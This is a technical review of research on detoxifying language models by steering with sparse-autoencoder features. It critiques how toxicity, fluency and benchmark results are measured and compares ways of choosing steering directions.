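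The judge is also instructed to ignore relevance and wider context, so a continuation that abandons the subject of the prompt can still get full marks for fluency. Gemma could therefore keep a stable fluency score by changing the subject wherever it would have written an insult.

### Why broken text scores as clean

As the "stupid essay" example showed, a single insult can determine Detoxify's score. *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, a Scientific American article by Detoxify's makers, also warns that the classifiers work best on text similar to their training data, which is online comments. A string of unrelated words is unlike those comments, and Detoxify has no separate score for nonsense. The string will probably get a low toxicity score if it contains no insult or swear word.

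Average toxicity scores can make a bad steering method look like a good one. Suppose a model's continuations have an average toxicity score of 0.45, and steering turns 90% of them into harmless gibberish that scores zero. If the other 10% are unchanged and still average 0.45, the overall average falls to 0.045. A method that reduced toxicity by 90% and kept every sentence readable would get the same average.

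Counting the continuations that are both fluent and non-toxic would distinguish the two methods. At most 10% of the first method's continuations could be both. Goyal and colleagues report toxicity and fluency separately, so their results don't include this count.

Choosing the best feature on the test prompts makes the scores slightly optimistic, because some features do well there by luck. It also favours features that break the text, since gibberish lowers the toxicity score.

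The usual solution is to choose the feature using some of the prompts and report its score on the rest. Even with half of the 1,199 prompts held out, the standard error of the average score would be at most about 0.02.

### What short greedy continuations hide

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so its output changes only when steering changes which token ranks first. Suppose a model gives a swear word a probability of 40% and a harmless word 35%, and steering changes these to 36% and 38%. The swear word disappears from the greedy output, so the steering looks completely successful, but sampling from the model's probabilities would still produce it 36% of the time. Greedy decoding can also hide a large reduction. If steering cut a swear word's probability from 80% to 45% and no other word overtook it, the greedy output wouldn't change.

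Greedy decoding also gives only one continuation per prompt, while a user may ask for many. If each random continuation had a 10% chance of being toxic, a user who sampled 25 would see at least one toxic continuation 93% of the time. The same prompt could score zero toxicity under greedy decoding.

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) randomly sampled one continuation of up to 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small for each prompt. On non-toxic prompts, about 4.2% of the continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective. Measuring the same rate with steering would show its effect in ordinary use.

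Outputs are limited to 20 tokens, about 15 words, so problems that would appear later are not measured. The next sentence may contain an insult, or the text may become less coherent as it gets longer, because the model predicts each token from the text so far, including its own mistakes.

### What the classifier counts as toxic

Unitary, which makes Detoxify, warns on Hugging Face's *toxic bert* page that the classifier is likely to flag swearing even in humorous or self-deprecating comments, and that this could disadvantage vulnerable minorities. One of Unitary's models is designed to reduce bias against identity terms, but the company says it still flags swearing regardless of intent.

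Perspective has similar problems. In its own early tests, Jigsaw found that Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, later studies found that Perspective flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often and missed some hate directed at marginalised groups.

These biases can distort the scores as well as the choice of features. If a direction makes a model mention gay people less often, the average toxicity score may fall even if the model insults them just as often. Xu, Pathak and colleagues found in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that several other detoxification methods made models less useful for text in African-American English and text that mentions minority identities. Goyal and colleagues recommend human review to avoid removing harmless profanity.

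Hostility without swear words is hard to measure. Surana and colleagues tested a different detoxification method on ToxiGen, a set of 274,000 machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups. About half of the statements are harmless, and almost all of the rest express prejudice without slurs. Perspective scored 100% of the continuations below 0.5 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and 98.5% on ToxiGen. But Perspective often misses implicit hate, so the true share of non-toxic continuations on ToxiGen could be lower.

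English results may not carry over to other languages either. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites an abusive Hindi word that Perspective scored at 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A classifier like this could give a model's toxic Hindi output a low toxicity score even before steering.

Even for English profanity, the size of a reduction in toxicity score is hard to interpret. *Bye Bye Perspective API* notes that scores from classifiers like these don't correspond to how severe a text is or how many people would object to it. Cutting the average score by two-thirds therefore doesn't mean readers would find the text two-thirds less offensive.

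### Benchmark results

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether steering damages general abilities. They ran seven multiple-choice benchmarks on both models with no intervention, with feature ablation, and with constant steering at strength 2.5. For each model, they averaged the results over the two layers.

Most differences were within the margin of error. Steering caused the largest drops. GPT-2 Small lost about 6% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and Gemma lost about 2% on RTE, which asks whether one statement follows from another. Goyal and colleagues conclude that steering preserves the models' knowledge and reasoning.

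At a steering strength of 2.5, nearly everything GPT-2 Small wrote was incoherent, yet its scores on questions about science and common sense hardly changed. This is partly because the model doesn't have to write anything in these benchmarks.

### How a multiple-choice benchmark works

Goyal and colleagues used the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks. Biderman and colleagues, who develop it, explain that turning a question into multiple choice avoids having to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. The program takes the question $x$ and a possible answer $y$ and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens:

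$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

It repeats this for every option and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. For some benchmarks, it also adjusts for the length of each option.

Suppose the question is "The capital of France is", and the options are Paris and Rome.

| | Probability of "Paris" | Probability of "Rome" | Probability of "of" | Benchmark answer | Generated text |
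|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Paris | Paris |
| Steered | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.9 | Paris | of of of |

Steering has made "Paris" 500 times less likely, but the benchmark score is the same because "Paris" is still more likely than "Rome". The nonsense word isn't one of the answer options, so the program doesn't include it in the comparison.

The scoring method also keeps the model's mistakes from compounding. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) describes it as teacher forcing, in which the program supplies the tokens of each answer instead of letting the model write them. The benchmark text is therefore always a well-formed question and answer. When GPT-2 Small generates text, a nonsense word becomes part of the context for the next word and can lead to more nonsense.

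Steering can make a model's text collapse even if its knowledge is intact, so benchmark scores can stay stable. This is consistent with Goyal and colleagues' explanation that steering makes it hard for the model to find replacement words. But the scores could also stay stable if the model had very little measurable knowledge to lose.

### GPT-2 Small was already close to chance

*HobbyLM* (Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan, 2026) tested unsteered GPT-2 Small on six of the seven benchmarks, and *LaMini-LM* (2023) reports the model's score on the seventh, RTE. The table compares these scores with random guessing.

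| Benchmark | Random guessing (%) | GPT-2 Small (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 39.6 | +14.6 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 31.2 | +6.2 |
| RTE | 50 | 54.2 | +4.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 27.4 | +2.4 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 51.5 | +1.5 |
| BoolQ | 50 | 49.9 | −0.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 22.5 | −2.5 |
| **Average** | **35.7** | **39.5** | **+3.8** |

GPT-2 Small's benchmark average would have fallen by less than 4 points even if steering had reduced the model to random guessing. In a separate test on five of these benchmarks, reported on Hugging Face's *gpt2-124m-ckpt* page, the model scored clearly above chance only on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag. The other three can't show whether steering preserved its knowledge.

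Steering probably lowered the BoolQ score by making the model give one answer more often. If the unsteered score was about 50%, the steered score was worse than guessing, which lost knowledge doesn't explain either. About 62% of BoolQ's correct answers are "yes", so a model that answered "no" more often than "yes" would score below 50% without losing any knowledge.

ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, gives the best evidence for Goyal and colleagues' conclusion. BoolQ had the largest drop, so the drop on ARC-Easy must have been smaller than 6%, which means the steered model kept more than half of its lead over random guessing there.

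But some of that lead may not depend on understanding the questions. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) tested a much larger model on four other benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande. When the model was shown only the answers, picking the one it rated most probable still beat random guessing, because some wrong answers are less plausible as text. A steered model could still favor the more plausible answers even if it could no longer process the question.

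The harness can separate the two effects by scoring every option a second time without the question, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes. Subtracting the second log-probability from the first shows how much the question changed the model's preference. If this difference persisted after steering, it would be much better evidence that GPT-2 Small still understood what it was reading.

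Other tests would also be more informative for such a small model. GPT-2 Small scored 62.2% on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense that Goyal and colleagues didn't use, so its score could fall about 12 points before reaching the 50% expected from guessing. Perplexity on ordinary text would show the problem in the Paris example, because it depends on the probability the model gives each correct word, not on whether that word is more probable than a few alternatives.

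Gemma's stable scores are more informative. In Ganesan and colleagues' tests, a recent model with only 360 million parameters scored 68% on ARC-Easy. Gemma-2-2B is seven times that size, and its scores have much more room to fall. A 2% drop on RTE is well within the noise, since the benchmark has only 277 test questions and a standard error of about 3 points.

### Refusal steering lowered benchmark scores

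In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues got a very different result when they steered Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, to refuse harmful requests. Clamping a refusal feature to 10 or 12 at one layer raised the refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts from 58% to 91% and 96%, respectively. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B with a different feature and SAE.

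The table shows accuracy on MMLU (school and professional subjects), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems).

| Model | Clamp value | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | None | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 12 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 | 60.7 |

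The steered Phi-3 Mini's accuracy on MMLU fell even in harmless subjects such as mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers, so refusals don't explain the drop. The drop may partly come from a shift in answer preference like the one suspected on BoolQ, because the steered model chose option C much more often than any other letter.

Accuracy fell by as much or more when O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy instead, so the damage wasn't specific to refusal. In one answer, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. A judge that rates only fluency could give that sentence the highest score.

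Several differences could explain why Gemma's scores held up and these didn't. O'Brien and colleagues amplified features while Goyal and colleagues subtracted them, and the steering vectors may have differed in size relative to the residual stream. The benchmarks also differ. GSM8K requires the model to write out its reasoning, so one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. None of Goyal and colleagues' benchmarks would detect that kind of failure. Running MMLU and GSM8K on the steered, instruction-tuned Gemma would show whether subtracting toxic features does less damage to the model's abilities.

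The two studies also show that either coherence or benchmark accuracy can fall without the other. GPT-2 Small wrote nonsense while its accuracy stayed about the same, and Phi-3 Mini lost accuracy although its text stayed coherent overall.

### Can steered Gemma still explain why slurs are harmful?

Goyal and colleagues argue that detoxification should stop a model from using toxic language without making it forget what the language means. To test this, they asked the instruction-tuned Gemma about the history of a swear word, why a list of offensive words is harmful, and why racial slurs are harmful. They applied per-token steering at layers 10 and 20, with strengths 1 and 2.

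The researchers read the answers and judged that the steered model had kept its knowledge. At both steering strengths, for example, it described racial slurs as rooted in a history of oppression. The main difference was that it censored or altered some of the offensive words, which they consider the ideal outcome.

The test is encouraging but very small. The paper shows the openings of answers to three questions, without scoring them or counting errors. Goyal and colleagues also censored the published answers with asterisks, so readers can't tell which asterisks came from the model.

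A difference between one steered and one unsteered answer may have nothing to do with steering, because the unsteered answers also differ from each other. The paper prints one set of unsteered answers beside the layer 10 results and another beside the layer 20 results. For the question about the history of the swear word, one unsteered answer begins by describing the word's long history and the other by warning that some words are hurtful.

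Per-token steering is also the gentlest method in the study, and most words in a polite explanation of slurs wouldn't trigger it. Constant steering at strength 2.5 reduced toxicity the most, but Goyal and colleagues don't report this test at that setting. A stronger test would use many questions with checkable answers, such as which of two sentences is insulting, and compare accuracy with and without constant steering.

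### What changes when Perspective closes

Perspective shuts down on December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the comparison between it and Detoxify on new continuations. The closure doesn't affect Goyal and colleagues' main results, which use Detoxify. To repeat those results exactly, though, a researcher would need to know which Detoxify model Goyal and colleagues used, and they don't name it.

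The closure matters more for studies that used Perspective as their main measure. A model tested in 2027, for example, will have no Perspective score to compare directly with Lee and colleagues' 0.453 for unsteered GPT-2 Medium. Researchers could still compare the two models by scoring both sets of continuations with the same open classifier, but only if they have the original text or can regenerate it.

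Perspective scores were hard to compare even while the service was running, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without assigning version numbers. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes rescoring old text with a newer version. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, the rescoring moved about 10,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way, cutting the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public benchmark. A steering method compared with an older published score could therefore have looked better only because the classifier had changed.

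*Bye Bye Perspective API* releases Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use this archive to check how a new classifier differs from Perspective on those texts, but the archive has no scores for the new text that a steered model writes. For new studies, the paper recommends human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights reported alongside them. If steering papers also published their models' continuations, others could rescore them with later classifiers.

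## Which features make good steering directions?

A feature that fires on toxic text may have little effect on whether the model writes it. Features 14326 and 11992, at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, both fire on toxic words, yet steering with 14326 reduced toxicity far more. Goyal and colleagues found this only by trying every candidate. Other teams have looked for quicker ways to tell good directions from bad ones.

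### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which directly change what the model writes. They score each feature for both roles using a list $L$ of the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most, according to the logit lens.

For the input score, they take up to 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly and note the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that appear in $L$:

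$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and then run it again with the feature strongly amplified. In each run, they find the token from $L$ that the model ranks highest. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

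Suppose the vocabulary has 250,000 tokens and the highest-ranked token from the list starts at rank 5,000, with a probability of 0.00001. If amplifying the feature moves a listed token to rank 1 and gives it a probability of 0.6, the output score is about 0.6.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features at each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers and found that few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and the pattern reversed in the last third. Both scores were low in the layers between.

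The logit lens alone doesn't separate the two kinds of feature. One feature at layer 8 promotes variants of "primary" according to the logit lens and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school" instead of writing "primary", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A swear-word feature could behave the same way. Subtracting its direction would then remove information about a swear word already in the text without making another one less likely.

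Filtering features by output score made steering more successful. Arad and colleagues generated 50 short continuations per feature and counted how many tokens from the feature's list appeared in each. Without filtering, the average was 0.5 to 0.6 for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4, while removing the same number at random made no real difference.

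Part of this gain comes from choosing later layers, since features in layers 16 to 25 of Gemma-2-2B already averaged about 0.8 without filtering. The test is also partly circular, because the output score and the success count use the same 20 tokens. A feature that makes "hair" likely after one prompt will probably make it likely after others. In the AxBench benchmark, a language model judges the text instead, which gives more independent evidence that the filter helps.

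### Adding a concept is not the same as removing one

All of these tests add a concept, whereas detoxification removes one. Subtracting a direction instead of adding it doesn't make the output score a test of removal. If a swear word has a probability of 0.00001 after "In my experience,", subtracting a toxic direction can lower it by at most 0.00001. A removal test would need prompts that invite an insult and would measure how far the combined probability of insulting words falls.

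A high output score is still some evidence that a direction would work in reverse. Small pushes in opposite directions have roughly opposite effects, although the pushes in *Breaking Bad Tokens* weren't small.

Filtering by output score could also reject useful features. Feature 14326 is about 42% of the way through Gemma, where output scores are usually close to zero, yet it reduced toxicity as much as the best feature at layer 20. It may have an unusually high output score for its layer, or it may change the tone of the text rather than promote particular words, with later layers determining the words. Goyal and colleagues don't report output scores for their features, but computing one takes only one extra run of the model.

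Features with high scores in both roles tend to promote words that often accompany their top token. When Arad and colleagues amplified one whose top token was "contact", the model kept writing "lenses". Subtracting a feature whose top token is an insult might therefore mainly suppress the rest of a stock phrase rather than the insult itself.

### Why activations don't determine effects

Most researchers find features with ranking methods that measure which activations are associated with toxic text. Steering is an intervention, and Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that observational measurements like these generally can't determine what an intervention will do.

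A small example shows why. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which happen to be equal in every text anyone has examined. The observed vectors are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the model's tendency to write an insult, $F$, is 1, 2 and 3. Three different rules fit these observations perfectly:

| Rule inside the model | Fits the data? | Effect of subtracting one unit along (1, 0) |
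|---|---|---|
| $F = x_1$ | Yes | Falls by 1 |
| $F = x_2$ | Yes | No change |
| $F = 2x_2 - x_1$ | Yes | Rises by 1 |

Steering turns (3, 3) into (2, 3), a vector that no text in the sample produces. The observations therefore don't determine whether the tendency rises or falls, or by how much. Neither more texts of the same kind nor a better statistic would help.

The proof strictly applies only if the steering direction has a component along which the observed activations never vary. Guo and colleagues compared at most eleven prompts at a time, so nearly all of each steering direction lay outside the observed variation. Activations from a large and varied collection of text would probably vary at least slightly in every direction. The proof would then no longer rule out finding an answer by observation, but two features that nearly always fire together would still be very hard to tell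 apart.

### Predicting the effect from gradients

Researchers who can run the model have another option, which is to calculate its sensitivity directly. The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ measures how fast an output $F$ changes as each coordinate of the residual stream changes. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to the stream changes the output by approximately

$$\Delta F \approx \delta \cdot \nabla F(x)$$

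Ablation adds $-h_f v_f$ and constant steering adds $-\alpha_f v_f$, so the predictions are

$$\Delta F_{\text{ablate}} \approx -h_f\,(v_f \cdot \nabla F), \qquad \Delta F_{\text{steer}} \approx -\alpha_f\,(v_f \cdot \nabla F)$$

If the intervention changes several tokens, the total prediction is the sum of the predictions for each token. Guo and colleagues average this total over prompts and call the result the intervention attribution.

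We can illustrate the calculation with the three-dimensional SAE from the first worked example. Let $F$ be the log-probability of a swear word, and suppose its gradient at one token is (0.2, 0.1, 0.5).

| Feature | Activation | $v_f \cdot \nabla F$ | Effect of ablation | Effect of subtracting 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 2 | 0.20 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| Insult | 3 | 0.46 | −1.38 | −2.30 |
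| Cooking | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Place name | 0 | −0.14 | 0 | +0.70 |

The insult feature is the best choice here for both subtraction and ablation. Subtracting the place-name direction would make the swear word more likely, and ablating that feature would do nothing because it isn't active.

The method takes little compute. One backward pass, the same calculation used to train a model, gives the gradient for a prompt. Multiplying that gradient by the decoder matrix gives a prediction for every feature in the SAE at once.

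Guo and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE for each. They compared the predictions with those of a linear probe, which estimated how the output changes with the last token's position along a feature's decoder direction. They then ablated single features and checked whether each method had predicted the right sign, meaning whether the correct answer would become more or less likely. The last column of the table shows how often, in a steering test, the feature chosen by gradient had the largest effect of the candidates.

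| Model | Right sign, gradient (%) | Right sign, probe (%) | Strongest feature found by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 92 | 21 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91 | 22 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93 | 17 | 4 of 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 35 | 4 of 4 |

The probe did worse than a coin flip at predicting the sign of an effect, partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe used only the last token, so it predicted no effect for a feature that fired only earlier in the prompt. For about a third of the ablations in GPT-2 Small and the two Gemma models, the gradient predicted a noticeable effect and the probe predicted almost none. A probe that used every token would probably get more signs right, though Guo and colleagues found that probes that averaged over tokens still overestimated the effects.

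In the steering test, the gradient identified the strongest feature in 16 of 28 cases, compared with three for a more elaborate statistic based on activations and one for the probe. However, the gradient missed the strongest feature in more than half of the Gemma cases.

The eleven tasks covered capital cities and other facts, simple arithmetic, antonyms, and patterns within the prompt, each with a single correct answer. None involved toxicity, which has no single answer to track, so a researcher would first have to choose an output to measure. One option is the combined log-probability of a set of insulting words, measured on prompts that invite them. This would miss insults made of ordinary words, but it would test a feature's influence on the output instead of its activation on the input.

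Gradients also become less reliable as steering strength increases, because the model's response isn't linear. When Guo and colleagues steered by one maximum activation, the predicted sign of the effect was right for nearly every feature. At five times the maximum, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Most of Goyal and colleagues' steering strengths fall between these two. They also steered every token, while Guo and colleagues steered only the last one. Gradients could shorten a list of toxic features, but researchers would still need to test the remaining ones by steering at full strength.

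### Changes in the model's confidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, select features without using a list of tokens. They amplify a feature and measure how far this changes the model's confidence in its next token. In the version that worked best, the measure is

$$C = -\log p_{\max}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely token. Despite the name "token confidence", a lower value means a more confident model. If amplifying a feature raises the top probability from 0.3 to 0.9, $C$ falls from 1.20 to 0.11. They look for large changes in either direction.

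With SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, selecting features this way raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 2, while selecting them by output score gave 0.233. The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because they tried several groups of highly ranked features and kept the best group for each SAE.

Like the output score, this measure comes from work on adding a concept. It also doesn't account for which words become more or less likely, so a feature for legal boilerplate could rank as highly as one for swearing. For detoxification, it would be useful only as a second filter, after another method has found features related to toxicity.

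Wang and colleagues also tested whether SAEs with more accurate automatic explanations are better for steering. Across 90 SAEs for three models, the rank correlation between explanation accuracy and steering performance was only 0.30. It dropped to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero, when they considered only the features selected by token confidence. They compared whole SAEs, so a clearly labelled feature may still steer better than an obscure one in the same SAE. But the result gives little support for choosing steering features by their labels.

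### Predicting side effects

A direction that reduces toxicity may also have unintended effects. Duan tested whether simple statistics about a feature can predict these effects before steering, using 300 features in each of four models, including GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. Duan used texts from Wikipedia articles and added one unit of the decoder direction at the last token.

Duan measured two properties. Stability is high if steering changes the model's token scores similarly across contexts. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer's SAE that shift noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the token scores. The predictors included how often a feature fires, how strongly its direction promotes particular tokens, and how closely other decoder directions surround it.

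Duan fitted a regression on some features and tested it on the rest. Duan then ran a separate test on new text, comparing features the regression predicted to be clean with those it predicted to be messy.

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of predicted and measured stability | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured count of shifted features | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Stability, clean and messy features | 0.610 and 0.538 | 0.174 and 0.214 |
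| Collateral spread, clean and messy features | 3.49 and 4.01 | 0.433 and 0.450 |

The statistics predicted both stability and collateral spread well in GPT-2 Small. In Gemma, they barely predicted stability. Features predicted to be clean were slightly less stable than those predicted to be messy, though the difference could be due to chance. Their collateral spread was lower, but the drop, while real, was tiny. This is a drawback for detoxification, because Gemma is the model where strong steering works.

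The best predictor also differed between models. In GPT-2 Small, the best single predictor was crowding, and features with more crowded directions shifted more features in the later layer (a correlation of 0.47). In Gemma, the length of a feature's encoder weights best predicted stability, when stability was measured with a penalty for reversed effects. To screen toxic features in a new model, a team would first have to measure side effects for a few hundred features and refit the regression.

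The result in Gemma may be weak partly because the push was so small. The model's residual stream vectors are hundreds of units long, so the effects of a one-unit push may have been too faint to measure well. In GPT-2 Small, Duan also tried pushes of 0.5 and 2 units. The advantage in stability held at both sizes, but the advantage in collateral spread faded at 2. Goyal and colleagues subtracted far more than 2 units, so even the GPT-2 Small results may not apply to their settings.

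### Crowded directions need smaller pushes

Khan and colleagues found that crowding also has a benefit. Features with crowded decoder directions generally needed a smaller push to raise a model's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points. The rank correlation between crowding and the smallest sufficient push was −0.29 at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B with a 16,384-feature SAE, and −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

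A proposed explanation is that steering along one direction also moves the residual stream along neighbouring directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, a push of 10 units along one moves the stream 4 units along the other. This helps if the neighbours also promote refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easy-to-steer features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features.

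The same overlap could explain the side effects in GPT-2 Small. Subtracting a swearing feature's direction would be more effective if its neighbours represent insults, but would also affect harmless text if they represent slang or strong emotion. Counting the neighbours doesn't distinguish these cases, so it would make sense to check which text activates them.

Crowding helps to rank features but is too crude to set the steering strength. Khan and colleagues' regression explained almost none of the variation in the strength each feature needed. They tested only positive steering, which adds refusal, and left suppression for later work.

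### Does a larger SAE give better directions?

The size of an SAE's dictionary may also affect how well its features steer. Goyal and colleagues repeated constant steering at both Gemma-2-2B layers with an SAE of 65,536 features instead of 16,384. When they used the best feature from each SAE, the toxicity score was on average 0.062 higher with the larger SAE.

They attribute this to feature splitting, in which one feature of a small SAE appears as several narrower features in a larger one. In an example they cite from earlier work, a feature for words starting with L split into one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Similarly, a general feature for swearing might split into features for angry and joking swearing. Subtracting only one would leave much of the other in place.

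*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) lists features from a 65,536-feature SAE for Gemma-2-2B, including one that responds to strong frustration or anger, one to vulgar sexual expressions, and one to profanity and strong negative emotions. The profanity feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.20 with the anger feature's and 0.24 with the sexual feature's. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the profanity direction is related to the other two, but it is still closer to perpendicular than to parallel with each of them.

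To counter splitting, Goyal and colleagues added up the decoder directions of all the toxic features they had found in the larger SAE and multiplied the sum by the average steering factor:

$$x' = x - \bar{\alpha} \sum_{f} v_f$$

This cut the gap between the two SAEs from 0.062 to 0.01, and the text stayed fluent.

### Why the sum helps

Suppose a model represents swearing in two dimensions. The first coordinate measures the amount of swearing, and the second is positive for angry swearing and negative for joking swearing. The small SAE has one general feature with the direction (1, 0). The larger SAE has an angry feature, (0.8, 0.6), and a joking feature, (0.8, −0.6). Both have length one, and their cosine similarity is 0.28. Every steering factor is 20.

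| What the experimenter subtracts | Change in swearing | Change from joking to angry | Length of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| General feature, small SAE | −20 | 0 | 20 |
| Angry feature, larger SAE | −16 | −12 | 20 |
| Sum of both features | −32 | 0 | 32 |
| Sum, shortened to length 20 | −20 | 0 | 20 |

Subtracting the angry feature reduces swearing by only 16 units, because part of the push goes into moving the text 12 units towards the joking kind. Adding the angry and joking features together cancels their differences and reinforces what they share, so the sum points in the same direction as the general feature.

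The sum is also a longer push, 32 units instead of 20. Goyal and colleagues average the steering factors but not the directions, so the length grows with the number of features. For $n$ features whose directions have an average cosine similarity of $c$, it is

$$\bar{\alpha}\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\,c}$$

If the directions were perpendicular, the sum of the three to eight features they kept per layer would be 1.7 to 2.8 times as long as an average single push. If the directions had a similarity of 0.2, it would be 2.0 to 4.4 times as long. Constant steering reduces toxicity more at higher strengths, so the extra length might have closed much of the gap even if the summed direction were no better. Shortening the sum to the length of a single push, as in the last row of the table, would separate the effect of length from the effect of direction. Eshraghi and colleagues avoid the problem by rescaling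 their sum.

Adding more features doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues tested four existing methods that each steer Gemma-2-2B with many SAE features at once. The methods raised the success rate on a detoxification task from 62.5% without steering to between 71.3% and 73.8%. They then filled part of each selection with close neighbours of the top-ranked features, keeping the total the same. One method improved by 4.2 points, but the other three gained less than one point. In a separate comparison, making the selections ten times as large lowered the success rate by 1.4 to 3.3 points.

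Errors in the original selection limit what neighbours can add. Of the five features ranked highest by the difference between toxic and non-toxic text, one had a label about creativity, one about relationships and one about medical test results. The neighbours of such features are no more relevant to toxicity than the features themselves. Goyal and colleagues had already removed irrelevant features by hand, which may be one reason their sum worked so well.

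### What one pair of SAEs can show

Goyal and colleagues found that a larger dictionary doesn't always give better steering directions. They compared only one SAE of each size at each layer, so the result can't show that larger dictionaries are generally worse.

The choice of feature alone could produce a gap this large. Features 14326 and 11992 come from the same SAE, yet their toxicity scores at strength 2.5 differed by 0.21, more than three times the average gap between the two SAE sizes. If the search of the larger SAE missed its best toxic feature, that SAE would look worse than it is. Two SAEs can also differ in sparsity and random initialization, either of which can change the features they learn.

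The steering factor may also contribute. If the narrower features in the larger SAE have lower maximum activations, the same nominal strength subtracts less.

Khan and colleagues avoided that problem by using the same absolute pushes for both SAE sizes, and they found almost no difference. At layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, 12 of 100 refusal features from the smaller SAE failed to reach the target within the range they tested, compared with 11 of 100 from the larger one. The average push among the rest was 3.39 units for both. The larger SAE was more crowded, as feature splitting would predict, with an average similarity of 0.55 between a feature's direction and its nearest neighbour, compared with 0.39 in the smaller one. This was a different task that added a behaviour instead of removing one, but splitting evidently doesn't always make individual features harder to steer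 with.

Gemma Scope includes SAEs of several sparsities at each size, so researchers could compare sizes properly without training anything new. They would select features from each SAE on one set of prompts, steer with vectors of equal length, and measure toxicity on another set. If the larger SAEs still did worse across several sparsities, feature splitting would be a much more convincing explanation.

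## How does it compare with other ways to reduce toxicity?

At high strengths, steering with decoder directions lowered toxicity scores more than any of the five other methods Goyal and colleagues tried. In GPT-2 Small, its advantage was largest at strengths where the text was unreadable, so the Gemma-2-2B result is more useful. Later studies have compared SAE steering with other ways of editing a model's activations, and the results depend heavily on how researchers choose the features.

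### The five baselines

**Prompting** leaves the model alone. Goyal and colleagues put a short safety instruction before every prompt, beginning "Only generate non-toxic content."

**Fine-tuning** continues the model's training on example text. The examples came from pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations that Lee and colleagues had generated for their study of GPT-2 Medium. Goyal and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on the examples for three passes and Gemma for one. For Gemma, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

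**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses the same pairs but trains on the contrast within each one. If $y^+$ is the non-toxic continuation of a prompt and $y^-$ the toxic one, the loss is

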